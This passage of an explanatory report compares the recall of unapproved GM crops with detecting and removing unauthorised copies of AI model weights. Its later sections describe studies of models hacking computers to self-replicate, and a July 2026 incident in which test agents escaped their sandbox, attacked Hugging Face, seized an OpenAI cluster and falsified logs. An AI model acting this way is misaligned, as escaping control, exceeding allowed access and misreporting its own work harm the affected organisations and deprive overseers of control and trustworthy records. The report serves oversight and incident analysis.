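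| 2024.6689 | 5 September 2024 | Slovenia | Rice noodles | Unapproved GMO | Potential risk |
| 2024.8697 | 25 November 2024 | Netherlands | Rice noodles | GMO | Potential risk |
| 2024.9606 | 27 December 2024 | Portugal | Rice cakes | Unauthorised GMO | Potential risk |
| 2025.4265 | 6 June 2025 | Finland | Miso paste | Unauthorised GM rice | Potential risk |
| 2025.4584 | 19 June 2025 | Netherlands | Organic rice noodles | Cry1Ab/Ac | Not serious |
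| 2025.4786 | 26 June 2025 | Finland | Miso paste | Unauthorised GM rice | Potential risk |
| 2025.6025 | 7 August 2025 | Finland | Miso paste | Unauthorised GM rice | Potential risk |
| 2025.7396 | 26 September 2025 | Spain | Rice cake | Prohibited GMO | Serious |
| 2026.2061 | 12 March 2026 | Netherlands | Rice noodles | Cry1Ab/Ac | Potential risk |

Cry1Ab/Ac is the insect-resistance gene in Bt63, but similar genes occur in other Chinese GM rice. T-NOS is even less useful for identifying the GM event, because this short sequence marks the end of a gene in many GM crops. None of the 11 alerts identifies a specific event. The risk ratings are also little help in judging the rice, since Dutch inspectors rated the same finding in noodles "not serious" in 2025 and a "potential risk" in 2026. National officials choose the rating, and the goods are illegal regardless.

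All 11 products were processed foods, and two carried an organic label, although organic rules forbid GM ingredients. The manufacturers may well not have known that they were using GM rice. A noodle factory typically uses flour or broken rice from many farms, and a laboratory that finds the gene in the noodles cannot tell which farm supplied the GM rice.

Inf'OGM's counts show how the alerts have changed over a longer period:

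| Origin of GM rice in EU alerts | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 2 | 1 | 0 | 8 |
| Vietnam | 0 | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Other countries | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 5 | 5 | 10 | 14 |

The increase may reflect more contaminated rice, more imports or more testing. The alerts do not show which, because they record failures but not the number of products tested, and Inf'OGM notes that they do not include every detection. An Austrian survey found no violation in 60 samples of rice and rice products from across the country (AGES's *Genetically modified food*). But even a random sample of 60 would have a one-in-twenty chance of including no GM rice if almost 5% of such products contained it.

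The Vietnamese cases also show a limit of controls tied to one country. The 2011 measures apply to products that originate in China or come from there. The European Commission's *Rapid Alert System for Food and Feed (RASFF) Report* (2024) lists two alerts that Germany issued in June and July 2024 about GM rice in Vietnamese noodles. Neither was a border rejection. The rice may have been grown in Vietnam or imported from China as an ingredient, and the alerts do not show which.

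### Why rejections have not ended the supply

A border inspection stops one consignment but does not affect the seed supply. The exporter loses a container of noodles and can then change supplier or sell elsewhere. The farmer who grew the GM rice has probably sold it months earlier and may never hear of the rejection. European governments cannot inspect Chinese seed dealers or buy up a harvest, as Aventis and USDA did with StarLink.

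Farmers also have a reason to keep planting insect-resistant rice. Insect resistance protects the crop whenever stem borers attack and can save the cost of spraying, whereas LL601's herbicide tolerance was no use to rice growers. Bt63 began as a hybrid, and farmers normally buy new hybrid seed each year because saved seed grows unevenly. Bt63's persistence therefore suggests that someone has kept producing the seed or that breeders have moved the gene into other varieties.

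Chinese policy was ambiguous for years. In 2009 the agriculture ministry gave Bt63 and a related line safety certificates for production in Hubei, but the certificates did not allow commercial sale of the seed. In 2014 Chinese state television bought five packs of rice in Wuhan supermarkets, and tests found GM rice in three. Five packs are too few to estimate how common it was, but the result confirmed that GM rice was on sale in the city where scientists had developed it.

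Bt63 has a known developer, but European regulators have no authority over the university, and nobody has shown that the university supplied the rice in any rejected product. The developer of other GM rice may be unknown. China has no agreed stock of seed that it could replace and then declare clean, as Canada did with flax. The EU recorded no cases of GM rice from China in 2023 but eight in 2024, so a period without detections at the border is poor evidence that the rice has gone.

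The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 13 June 2013 amending Implementing Decision 2011/884/EU* (2013) calls for regular reviews of whether the special controls are still needed. The Commission ended its Bt10 checks after detections had stopped and Syngenta had withdrawn the seed. By March 2026, neither had happened with Chinese GM rice.

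## What decided how quickly each crop was found and cleared

Bt10 was gone from the maize trade about two years after its discovery, but GM rice from China is still reaching Europe after 20 years. Five things might explain such differences: a test that outsiders could run, a developer able to pay, a small seed stock that all later seed had to come from, a legal use for the affected grain, and an agreed stopping point.

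| | StarLink maize | Bt10 maize | LL601 rice | Triffid flax | Glyphosate-tolerant wheat | Chinese GM rice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Last authorised use or trial** | 2000 season, for feed and industry | None | Field trial, 2001 | Seed sales until 2001 | US trials until 2005 (Oregon, 2001) | No approval for sale |
| **First public detection** | September 2000 | March 2005 | August 2006 | September 2009 | May 2013 | 2005 in China, 2006 in Europe |
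| **Who found it** | Campaign groups | A seed manufacturer, then Syngenta | A rice buyer; Bayer identified it | A food company | A farmer | Greenpeace |
| **Did a test exist?** | Yes | Not for importers until April 2005 | A general GM test; Bayer had a specific one | A general GM test, then one for Triffid | Yes, from Monsanto | Yes |
| **Cause established?** | Partly | Yes, misidentified seed | No | No | Probably, in Montana only | No |
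| **How removal worked** | Buying the crop, testing and diverting grain | Withdrawing seed, testing exports | Barring one variety, testing seed | Testing deliveries, breeding clean seed | Removing stray plants, testing grain | Rejecting goods at the border |
| **How long it took** | 7½ years | 2 years | About a year in the US crop, longer in Europe | About 5 years | 2 months to reopen markets; more finds until 2019 | Unfinished |
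| **What ended it** | EPA judged more testing pointless | EU lifted its rule after clean tests | Clean seed; importers relaxed controls one by one | New certified seed | Negative grain tests | Nothing yet |

Small differences in how long the clean-ups took mean little, because each ended in a different way. StarLink's took seven and a half years if it ended when the FDA withdrew its testing advice, but about four and a half if it ended with the last positive test by USDA's grain inspectors.

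### Testing five explanations

Outside testing matters mainly for finding an unapproved crop. StarLink is the best example, because campaigners discovered it in its third season by sending taco shells to a laboratory. Bt10 went unnoticed for four seasons, partly because the cheap tests could not distinguish it from the legal Bt11.

Flax fits this explanation worst. European laboratories could detect the antibiotic-resistance gene in Triffid flax with a general GM test, but nobody reported the flax until eight years after Canada withdrew it. There was little reason to test flax when the only GM variety was supposedly gone. A test also doesn't remove a crop from trade once someone has found it, as two decades of border checks on Chinese rice show.

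A developer's spending can keep trade going. According to a trade group cited by GAO, American maize exporters lost no significant market share over Bt10, because Syngenta paid to test maize and divert whatever failed. Rice fits this explanation least well. Bayer was also a large company, yet American rice lost the European market. The outcomes probably differed because more rice cargoes failed. The EU recorded only one shipment containing Bt10, but its ports turned away many shipments of rice.

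Control of the seed supply did more to clear the crops. LL601 is the best example, because barring one variety nearly cleared it from the next southern harvest. Canada's clean-up of flax also depended on new seed, though it took longer. StarLink fits this pattern least well, because clean seed prevents new contamination but could not remove the 1999 harvest already in elevators and mills.

A legal outlet makes people more willing to report a problem. Farmers and elevators could sell StarLink for feed or ethanol, so a positive test did not make their grain worthless. Flax had outlets too, since Triffid was still legal as food in Canada and Europe went on buying flax for feed and industrial oil. But flax fits this pattern worst, because these sales used up the harvest and left the contaminated seed stocks untouched. An outlet can also let a crop leak into food, as happened with StarLink, which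 was licensed only for feed.

Bt10 comes closest to having an agreed end point. The European Commission reviewed its certificate rule twice and lifted it after 16 months without a positive American sample. StarLink had only forecasts, and sites kept testing long after positives had become rare. Wheat fits this pattern worst, because Japan and South Korea resumed buying within about two months, apparently without agreeing a standard in advance. Their tests had found nothing, so they had little to negotiate.

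Outside testing best explains how the crops were found, and control of seed best explains how they were cleared. But six cases are too few to separate five explanations. The Chinese rice case has no developer paying for removal, no common seed stock, no lawful outlet and no sign of ending, so it supports four of the explanations equally well and cannot show which matters most.

### The releases that nobody found

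The table includes only crops that someone noticed, and GAO's 2008 review has the same limitation. Third-party testing found four of the six known American releases the review lists (StarLink, Bt10, LL601 and LL604). A USDA inspection found ProdiGene's pharmaceutical maize, and Dow AgroSciences found its own Event 32, an insect-resistant maize.

A release could easily stay hidden, and outsiders might never have found Event 32 if Dow had not reported it. Dow estimated that farmers had planted about 72,000 acres with seed containing low levels of Event 32 in 2006 and 2007, nearly twice the area sown with Bt10. The company gave USDA its detection method, but the department said the test might not be sensitive enough to detect the traces it expected in commercial seed.

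GAO warned that the total number of unauthorised releases was unknown. USDA inspected only about a third of the field trials run under its simpler notification procedure. Its inspectors checked records and looked at the fields, but the department lacked the resources to develop routine genetic testing of the surrounding land. The EPA left most inspections of the trials it oversaw to the states, and neither the agency nor the states made them a priority. The FDA did not routinely check food for crops that were still under USDA regulation.

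USDA recorded 712 violations or possible violations of its rules between January 2003 and August 2007. It classed 98 as possible releases into the environment, including 33 involving animals and 17 involving the weather. Developers reported most of the incidents themselves. USDA concluded that none had caused environmental harm, but it could assess only the incidents it knew about.

Imports were another gap. APHIS's *Report on Genetically Engineered (GE) Plant Imports* (2012) summarises an audit by USDA's Inspector General, who judged the department's controls appropriate to the current risk but found none that would identify undeclared GM plants. In response, APHIS compared crops approved abroad with those it had cleared itself and found, for example, that Canada was producing a GM canola still regulated in the United States. Because the comparison relied mainly on lists of events that some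 government had approved, it was unlikely to reveal an abandoned trial crop like LL601, or seed that farmers were growing without permission.

A record of only detected cases can mislead even if every entry is correct. Suppose there were 20 releases, ten in crops that buyers test and ten in crops that nobody tests. Testing catches four of the first ten, and someone finds one of the second ten by chance. The record then contains five releases, four of them found by testing. Testing seems to have found 80% of releases when it found 20%, and releases seem much rarer in untested crops than in tested ones.

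GAO's count of four in six covers only known releases, so it does not show that outsiders find two-thirds of all releases. It is also a poor measure of how well developers find their own mistakes, since a company that destroys contaminated seed and tells nobody is never counted. The delays in the table make detection look faster than it is because they leave out crops that are still undetected. LL601 was found about five years after its last trial, but a crop from the same period that is still undetected would have been hidden for 25 years or more.

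This weakens the evidence on outside testing in particular. To measure how much a test helps, we would need to compare releases in crops that had a test with releases in crops that didn't, including releases nobody found. The table still shows how discoveries happened, but not how likely discovery was.

Regulators do sometimes make the discovery. In July 2026 Nigeria's biosafety agency announced that it had destroyed about 950 kilograms of unapproved GM cotton seed, as allAfrica's *Nigeria* (2026) reports. The agency credited its own intelligence gathering and surveillance, but it may also have had records to follow. Four months earlier it had suspended four GM cotton varieties after allegations that another official body had registered them without its approval. The names of two of those varieties included part of the name of the company to which the agency traced the seed.

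### GAO's monitoring proposal

In 2008 GAO recommended that USDA, the EPA and the FDA jointly monitor the GM crops already on sale that were most likely to affect the environment, other farmers or food safety. The agencies would choose these crops and decide in advance what evidence would show that monitoring was no longer needed.

All three agencies agreed only in part:

- **USDA** said its current regulations limited it to crops it still regulated, and to the risk that they might harm other plants. GAO replied that the law allowed USDA to regulate a crop again if new evidence showed such a risk.
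- **The EPA** considered existing checks sufficient for crops that make pesticides, because companies already had to report harmful effects.
- **The FDA** thought monitoring food from GM crops unnecessary. It added that random sampling for pharmaceutical or industrial compounds would be technically difficult and costly, and less effective than strict permits and targeted inspections.

The FDA's point about random sampling is persuasive. If one cargo in 1,000 contains an unapproved crop, an inspector must test about 3,000 randomly chosen cargoes for a 95% chance of including one that does. Checking seed stocks needs far fewer samples, as USDA's LL601 investigation showed. GAO's proposed programme would also have left out abandoned trial crops such as LL601, because it was limited to marketed crops.

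GAO later closed the recommendation as not implemented, noting that the three agencies had never worked together on such a strategy. The agencies did carry out GAO's two other proposals. The FDA published its early safety evaluations of new proteins, and in 2011 the agencies completed an agreement to share confidential information about GM plants.

GAO looked at the subject again in 2016 and found that USDA still had little data on how often GM and other crops mixed. USDA officials said nobody had specifically asked them to collect it. USDA had surveyed organic farmers but not farmers who grow non-GM varieties for buyers who want them kept separate, although the second group plants a much larger area. USDA's 2019 organic survey found GM material affecting about 3% of organic farms. GAO's recommendation to include the non-GM growers was still open in July 2024.

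### How American rules changed

After StarLink, the EPA ended feed-only licences and began requiring developers of pesticide-producing crops that it allowed in food or feed to provide a quick detection method. This made it more likely that outsiders would have a test, but only for crops whose developers sought approval. The requirement would not have covered Bt10, which Syngenta never submitted for approval, or LL601, which makes no pesticide.

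After the ProdiGene case, USDA tightened its oversight of pharmaceutical crops, with up to seven inspections of each trial. In 2007 it set out when it might take no action over traces of an unapproved crop, for example if the crop closely resembled one it had already cleared. This policy could spare American farmers an unnecessary clean-up, but it did not change what foreign buyers would accept.

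Besides the changes to records and trial distances, the LL601 investigation led USDA to suggest in 2007 that developers prepare plans for dealing with escapes. The 2008 Farm Bill required the department to act on these lessons and let it demand physical evidence such as seed. Previously, it could compel people to hand over only documents.

USDA took 12 years to write the new rules. It proposed a revision in 2008, received more than 88,000 comments and withdrew the proposal in 2015, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order re Summary Judgment* (2024). It withdrew a second proposal in less than a year. The third became the SECURE rule of May 2020.

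By then the emphasis had moved from preventing escapes to reducing unnecessary regulation. The SECURE rule exempted some plants that conventional breeding could also have produced, as well as new plants whose combination of crop, trait and biological mechanism USDA had already reviewed. Supporters could point to faster reviews, which took about 41 days on average according to the Congressional Research Service's *USDA's Regulation of Agricultural Biotechnology* (2026). The National Grain and Feed Association warned that the rule lacked transparency and could disrupt trade. Its concern was reasonable because the EU still approves each event separately and could reject one that USDA had never reviewed.

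The rule did little about the missing evidence in the LL601 case. It required developers to keep records for two years instead of one, but did not require any new kinds of records. Even under the longer limit, a developer could have discarded the LL601 records years before anyone needed them.

Farm, food-safety and environmental groups sued, arguing among other things that USDA had not done what the Farm Bill required. On 2 December 2024 the court annulled the rule. Bloomberg Law's *Genetically Engineered Organism Rule Gets Struck Down by Court* (2024) reports that the court held the agency had acted "arbitrarily and capriciously". The ruling was not retroactive, and APHIS said that its earlier decisions and active permits remained valid.

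The annulment restored the rules in force before 2020, presumably including the one-year limit on keeping records. Developers must again get a permit or notify USDA before a field trial of a regulated crop, and must petition the department to deregulate it. In November 2026, for instance, APHIS asked for comments on a petition to deregulate an insect-resistant maize from Pioneer (Bergeson, 2026, *APHIS Seeks Comment on Petition Seeking Determination of Nonregulated Status for Corn*).

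USDA plans to change the old system. In March 2026 the Congressional Research Service reported that the department was planning an interim rule with exemptions or simpler procedures for some low-risk plants, but had not yet published it. In May, USDA's *Request for Information on Modified Organisms Subject to the Plant Protection Act* (2026) asked whether the department's plant-pest rules should treat GM organisms differently from conventional ones at all. USDA invited views on field trials and trade, but none of the notice's eight questions was directly about how to find or remove an escaped crop.

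## Finding unauthorised copies of an AI model

Laboratories can recognise an unapproved crop because all plants from the same genetic modification event carry the same inserted DNA. The nearest equivalent in an AI model is its weights, the file of numbers that training produces. Anyone with this file and suitable computers can run the model. Copying the file leaves the original untouched, so the developer may not notice that it has been copied.

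### What counts as a copy

An unauthorised AI copy is a set of weights that someone holds or runs without the developer's permission, whether a person or an AI system made it. The simplest kind is an exact duplicate, which anyone who has the original can recognise at once because the two files match number for number.

Permission can depend on the use, as it did with StarLink. Some developers let anyone download their weights but restrict what people may do with them. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a startup that legally downloads such a model, trains it a little further and evades the licence by claiming to have built the model from scratch.

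Fine-tuning a model, which means training it further on new data, produces a derivative. This takes far less computing than training a model from scratch, so starting from someone else's weights is tempting. A derivative made without permission still counts as an unauthorised copy, because its weights are the developer's with adjustments.

A derivative of an AI model is like a new crop variety bred from a GM plant, but it is harder to recognise. One PCR test can find a genetic modification such as LL601 in any variety that carries it. Fine-tuning, however, can make small changes to weights throughout the file and may leave no section unchanged, so a test for derivatives has to measure how closely the whole model resembles the original.

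Some derivatives are closer to a true cross because they contain only part of the parent. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) matched the layers of two small Meta models to the specific layers of the larger Meta model they came from. It also detected layers shared by Mistral-7B and StripedHyena-7B, which come from different developers.

In distillation, a developer trains a new model on another model's answers. The new model may behave much like the original, but it contains none of the original's weights, so it is not an unauthorised AI copy. Distillation may still break the terms on which the original's developer sold access. Clearfield rice is a rough parallel because it tolerates a herbicide without any inserted gene.

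Zhu and colleagues treat a distilled model as independent of the model it learned from, while *Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) treats distillation as something an auditor should be able to detect. For a recall, the narrower definition of a copy, which excludes distilled models, is more practical because investigators can find and delete a stolen file, whereas people could argue indefinitely about how much one model had learned from another.

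### Comparing weights

A model fingerprint is a feature of a model's weights or outputs that reveals its origin. *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the field, distinguishes fingerprints from text watermarks, which help trace text that a model has written. A watermark might show that an essay came from a certain model, but not who was running the model.

If investigators have the suspect file, they can compare its weights with the original's. The test by Zhu and colleagues relies on the random weights that developers give a model before training it. Each layer of a model contains thousands of small computing units. Units in the same position in two separately trained models have no special connection, but they usually still resemble each other if one model is a fine-tuned version of the other.

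The test has three steps:

1. Compare the weights of every unit in a layer of one model with those of every unit in the same layer of the other.
2. Find the pairing of units that gives the greatest overall similarity.
3. Measure how closely this pairing follows the original order, with unit 1 matched to unit 1, unit 2 to unit 2 and so on.

If two models are unrelated, the pairing of their units is no better than a random shuffle. With only ten units, a random shuffle would put every unit in its original place about once in 3.6 million attempts. Real layers have thousands of units, so a close match is overwhelming evidence that the models have a common origin.

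Zhu and colleagues tried the test on 21 publicly available models with the same design as Meta's Llama 2. Twelve were fine-tuned versions of Llama 2, and the other nine were trained independently. Of the 210 possible pairs, 69 were related, and the test identified all 69. One of the fine-tuned models, Llemma, had further training equal to 37.5% of Llama 2's original training. The test also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, was derived from Llama 2.

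The 69 pairs are weaker evidence than 69 separate trials, because the same models appear in many of them. The false-positive rate is more certain, because the investigator chooses it. At a threshold of one in a million, the test will wrongly link an unrelated model about once in a million comparisons. This holds even if the investigator knows nothing about how the suspect model was made, as long as the developer trained its own model in the usual way.

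The first version of the test can miss a derivative if someone has altered the file to hide its origin. Zhu and colleagues designed a second version that tolerates many such changes, but its error rate has no mathematical guarantee. Related pairs scored close to 0. Scores for the 141 unrelated pairs were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, as expected by chance, so a threshold of 0.01 would wrongly flag one or two of them.

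Weight comparison does not yet work equally well on all models. *Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models* found that methods developed for text models were much worse at identifying models that also handle other inputs, such as images.

A larger practical problem is that the investigator needs both the suspected copy and the original. If the developer has never published its weights, only the developer can supply the original. Importers likewise had to rely on Syngenta for Bt10 DNA.

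### Comparing answers

Investigators can often send questions to a suspect model but cannot see its file, for instance when a company sells access to it online. They then have to judge from its answers whether it is a copy, which is somewhat like having to use a strip test instead of PCR.

Nikolić and colleagues designed a test for this situation. The investigator sends the same short, random prompts to the suspect model and to the model it may derive from, and records the first token (a word or part of a word) that each produces. The prompts leave the next word open, because almost any model would complete "To be or not to" in the same way. The similarity of the two models is

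μ = number of prompts with the same first token ÷ total number of prompts

A high μ is weak evidence by itself, because unrelated models also agree some of the time. The investigator compares the suspect with control models that are known not to be its parents. The test reports a match only if the suspect agrees with the possible parent significantly more often than with any control.

Suppose a suspect model agrees with the developer's model on 600 of 1,000 prompts, and with the closest control on 450. Chance would almost never produce so large a gap, but it could easily produce a gap between 470 and 450. But over 10,000 prompts, the same gap of two percentage points would be statistically significant.

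Nikolić and colleagues tested more than 600 models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. One group had models with 1 billion to 4 billion weights, and the other had models with fewer than 1 billion. For each suspect model, the test had to identify its parent among all the original models in its group.

| Prompts per model | Larger models: derivatives found | Larger models: matches that were correct | Smaller models: derivatives found | Smaller models: matches that were correct |
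|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 81% | 100% | 56% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 86% | 99% | 68% | 94% |
| 2,000 | 89% | 98% | 77% | 92% |

With 3,000 prompts, the test found 89% of the derivatives among the larger models and 82% among the smaller ones. More prompts reveal more derivatives but also more false matches, because the test picks up weak resemblances that have other causes. For example, two medical models may give similar answers simply because their developers trained them on similar texts.

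The accuracy of the matches depends heavily on the choice of controls. With only four randomly chosen controls, about 55% of matches were correct among the larger models and fewer than 10% among the smaller ones, which were more varied and included specialised medical and coding models.

A developer looking for copies of its own model has an easier task because it already knows which parent model to test for. When the parent was known, nearly all matches were correct, and the test found about the same share of derivatives as when the parent was unknown.

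These percentages depend on how many of the tested models are derivatives, so they are not false-positive rates. The researchers set the threshold so that chance alone would produce a false match in at most 5% of tests. That 5% is a design limit, not a measured rate, and it does not cover resemblances that come from similar training data.

The difference matters in a large search. Suppose a library holds 100,000 models, ten of them derivatives of a stolen one, and the test finds nine of the ten. If it wrongly flags 1% of the rest, the developer will have about 1,000 false matches to sort through. StarLink test strips had the same problem once most maize was clean. A match on answers is therefore best treated as a reason to obtain the weights and compare them.

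Extensive further training can change a derivative's answers so much that the test misses it. Nikolić and colleagues also assumed that the holder was not trying to defeat the test, but a thief may well try. Their models were small, so the results may not carry over to the most advanced systems. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), which proposes another answer-based method, acknowledges that such methods are less reliable than comparing weights, because a model's answers vary more than its weights do.

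### Can a model copy itself?

Crops can spread by reproducing, sometimes without human help. Researchers have begun testing whether AI models can do something similar. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) examined thirty models from eight families. The researchers connected each model to software that let it plan, enter commands on a computer and see the results.

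*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) set a harder task. The model had to break into another computer over a network and start a working copy there. The target computers had four kinds of security flaw, which the model had to find itself. Qwen models, whose weights are free to download, copied themselves. The models from Anthropic and OpenAI copied Qwen's weights, not their own.

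| Model | Weights it copied | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | Qwen | 81% |
| GPT-5.4 (OpenAI) | Qwen | 33% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Its own | 6–19% |

Progress had been fast. Among earlier models, Claude Opus 4 had succeeded in 6% of attempts and GPT-5 in none.

A new copy could also attack another computer and copy itself there. At a success rate of 33%, the number of copies would grow only if each copy attacked more than three suitable targets on average. Outside a test, many computers have no flaw that the model can exploit, and some owners would notice the intrusion and remove the copy.

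The experiment shows that a model can install and run a set of weights on a computer it has broken into. It does not show that Claude or GPT could obtain their own weights, which are on their developers' protected servers. That obstacle does not exist for a model with published weights. If such a model copied itself, the copy might not be unauthorised in the sense used here, since the developer lets anyone copy the weights, but breaking into the computer that runs it would still be a crime.

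An incident in July 2026 showed that models could also break into well-defended systems. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models that were supposed to have no internet access. Agents (copies of a model working through a task on their own) got onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluator METR, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages on an improvised message board and about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents had mainly been trying to learn how the test was scored.

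In its technical report, OpenAI says the agents took passwords and other credentials, some private data and four private code repositories from Hugging Face. On 19 July, agents also gained administrator control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. The report describes no theft of model weights in these events. But in its first public statement, which it updated twice that month, OpenAI did not say whether any weights had been taken (OpenAI, 2026).

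METR's investigation cannot settle the question, because it covered events only up to 13 July. The takeover of the research cluster, when the agents had the greatest access to OpenAI's systems, came six days later.

File sizes give some indirect reassurance. One private file that the agents downloaded was 731 megabytes. A model with 27 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up about 54 gigabytes, which is more than 70 times as much. The most advanced models are probably much larger. Transferring a model would therefore be easier to notice, if someone was monitoring the network. OpenAI has since added controls to detect unusually large transfers.

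By late 2026, researchers had shown that models could copy freely available weights to other computers. None of these accounts of the July incident reported that a model had taken its own secret weights, but this does not show that it has never happened. As with unapproved crops, the public record contains only the cases that someone found and disclosed.

### Where a copy might be

Public model libraries are the easiest place to search because the files are open to anyone, so an investigator can compare the weights directly. The library's records also need to be trustworthy. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reported that after the July attack, Hugging Face found no evidence that anyone had tampered with the public models it hosts.

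If a company sells online access to a copy but doesn't release the model file, investigators can still use a test based on the copy's answers. They need to be able to send hundreds or thousands of prompts, and the most expensive models can cost more than a dollar per prompt.

Rented computing is harder to search. A cloud provider knows which customer is paying for a machine, but it may not know which model the customer is running, and it would need a good reason to look through private files. The customer may not know either. During the July incident, an agent took over a program that another organisation was running on Modal, a cloud service, and used it to attack Hugging Face. According to OpenAI, Modal confirmed that its own platform had not been compromised. If the agent had left a copy of a model there, the billing records would have identified an innocent customer.

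Outsiders may be unable to detect a copy on a private machine if its holder does not publish it or let strangers use it, because they cannot inspect the file or query the model. The equipment can also be inconspicuous. In the experiment by Air and colleagues, the smaller Qwen model ran on a single data-centre chip. The best chance of finding such a copy is probably a record of how it got there or a tip from someone who knows about it.

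### Why random checks would fail

Suppose that five copies of a stolen model are running somewhere among a million servers. Inspectors choose 2,400 servers at random, the number of kernels that American mills tested for StarLink, and their check never misses a copy. By the formula used for maize, their chance of finding at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.000005)^2400 ≈ 1.2%

A sample of this size would detect StarLink 91% of the time if it made up 0.1% of the corn, but five copies among a million servers are 200 times rarer. For a 95% chance of finding at least one copy, inspectors would have to check about 450,000 servers, and for the same chance of finding all five, about 990,000.

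Random sampling worked for maize because mixing had spread StarLink through far more grain than the StarLink harvest itself. By contrast, each copy of an AI model sits on one server, or on a few working together, and neighbouring servers contain none of it.

Narrowing the search to likely servers helps far more than checking a few thousand extra ones. If only 20,000 of the million servers could run the model, and inspectors picked their 2,400 from those, the chance of finding at least one copy would rise from about 1% to 47%. Records of who had downloaded the file, or which machines had exchanged large amounts of data with the developer's network, could narrow the search further. Aventis similarly used seed sales lists to find the farms that had grown StarLink.

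OpenAI's investigation in July shows how tracing works with computers. On 20 July its staff found Hugging Face credentials in an outside account that the agents had used for storage. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these credentials because an attacker had stolen them, and it had found the same storage account in its own investigation. This let the two companies connect their cases within a day of the alert that started OpenAI's inquiry.

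Tracing depends on complete and accurate records. METR found that the data it received left out a small fraction of the agents' activity. The agents had also tried to falsify the records of their own work, and about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated contained false entries, all small. OpenAI said none of the attempts it observed had affected the logs its monitoring systems use.

A developer can overlook a version of its model even on its own computers, where it has full access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the company quarantined the weights of the research model that had driven the attack. According to the technical report, staff had shut down all work with that family of models and locked away the weights by 23 July. Six days later they had to shut down one more saved version, which had not been stolen and had been receiving little traffic on OpenAI's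 own systems.

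## Removing unauthorised AI copies: which crop lessons hold

Finding one copy of a stolen model does not remove the others. In the best-known leaks so far, the weights stayed in circulation, and one of the developers barely tried to get them back.

### What happened after earlier leaks

In February 2023 Meta offered LLaMA, a language model in four sizes, to researchers who applied for access and agreed to a noncommercial licence. A week later somebody posted a link to the whole package on 4chan, an anonymous message board, according to *Runaway LLaMA*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The link used BitTorrent, where people who download a file also pass pieces of it to others. No central server holds the file, so no single company can delete it. Users also put the weights on websites including GitHub and Hugging Face.

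Meta responded with copyright notices. In Meta's *Notice of Claimed Infringement* (2023), sent on 20 March, a contractor asked GitHub to remove a project called llama-dl, which Meta accused of hosting LLaMA or helping people download it. The contractor had looked at a sample of other users' copies of the project and believed that most or all of them infringed in the same way. In response to this one notice, GitHub acted against all 403 projects in the network, but it had no control over the torrents, which the news site CyberScoop had described as an easy way to get the model.

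In July 2023 Meta released a successor, Llama 2, which almost anyone could download. This made the leaked weights less valuable but did not remove any copies of them.

Mistral responded more mildly to the leak of Miqu, a model that appeared on 4chan in January 2024. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access had leaked it, according to VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model*. The file was watermarked and quantised (its numbers had been rounded to make it smaller). Mensch suggested on its Hugging Face page that the uploader might consider giving credit, but he did not demand its removal.

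Mensch called Miqu an old model, but in most early tests by users it matched or beat Mixtral, the strongest model Mistral had released openly, according to The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse*. Mistral probably had little to gain from a takedown once so many people had the file.

Withdrawing a model within a few hours can be too late to prevent copies. In April 2024 Microsoft researchers released WizardLM 2 and soon withdrew it because they had missed a required test for toxic output. By then several people had downloaded the model and uploaded it again, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test*.

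A theft from Fireworks AI in October 2026 is still unresolved. The company, which runs and trains models for more than 10,000 customers, discovered on 6 October that intruders had used its internal credentials. In its first notice, three days later, it reported that they had accessed passwords and keys but that it had found no sign of leaked model data, according to Yang's *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (2026), a Chinese news report. On 9 November it said the breach had also affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" in a limited set of accounts, according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026).

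Intruders had broken in again on 24 October, this time through an outside cloud provider, according to Greig (2026) in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*. Fireworks revoked the stolen credentials, notified customers and went to the police. These steps can prevent further theft but do not retrieve a stolen file. Yang says the attackers wanted access tokens to resell, so they may have taken the unfinished weights incidentally. By 11 November, the company had not announced that it had recovered the weights, and it was still investigating.

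Some losses involve no copy that could be recalled. *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026) reports that in September 2026 three US agencies accused China-based companies of extracting the abilities of American models. The agencies were describing distillation, so there was no stolen file to delete.

### Who could remove a copy today

Model libraries can act fastest because they control their own websites, but the legal basis for removal is weaker than the LLaMA takedown suggests. Anyone whose project GitHub has disabled can file an objection. GitHub's *Guide to Submitting a DMCA Counter Notice* says the company then waits 10 to 14 days and restores the material unless the copyright owner sues. A developer who sues might also lose, because it is unsettled whether copyright protects weights when an automated training process, rather than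 a human author, sets the numbers.

Cloud providers can suspend a customer or switch off a machine. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) says that shutting down an AI system that runs only in data centres is relatively simple technically. If copies have spread to personal computers, tracking them down could be "effectively impossible".

Courts can order a known person to delete a file and punish them for disobeying, but they can do little about an anonymous downloader or someone in a country that ignores the order.

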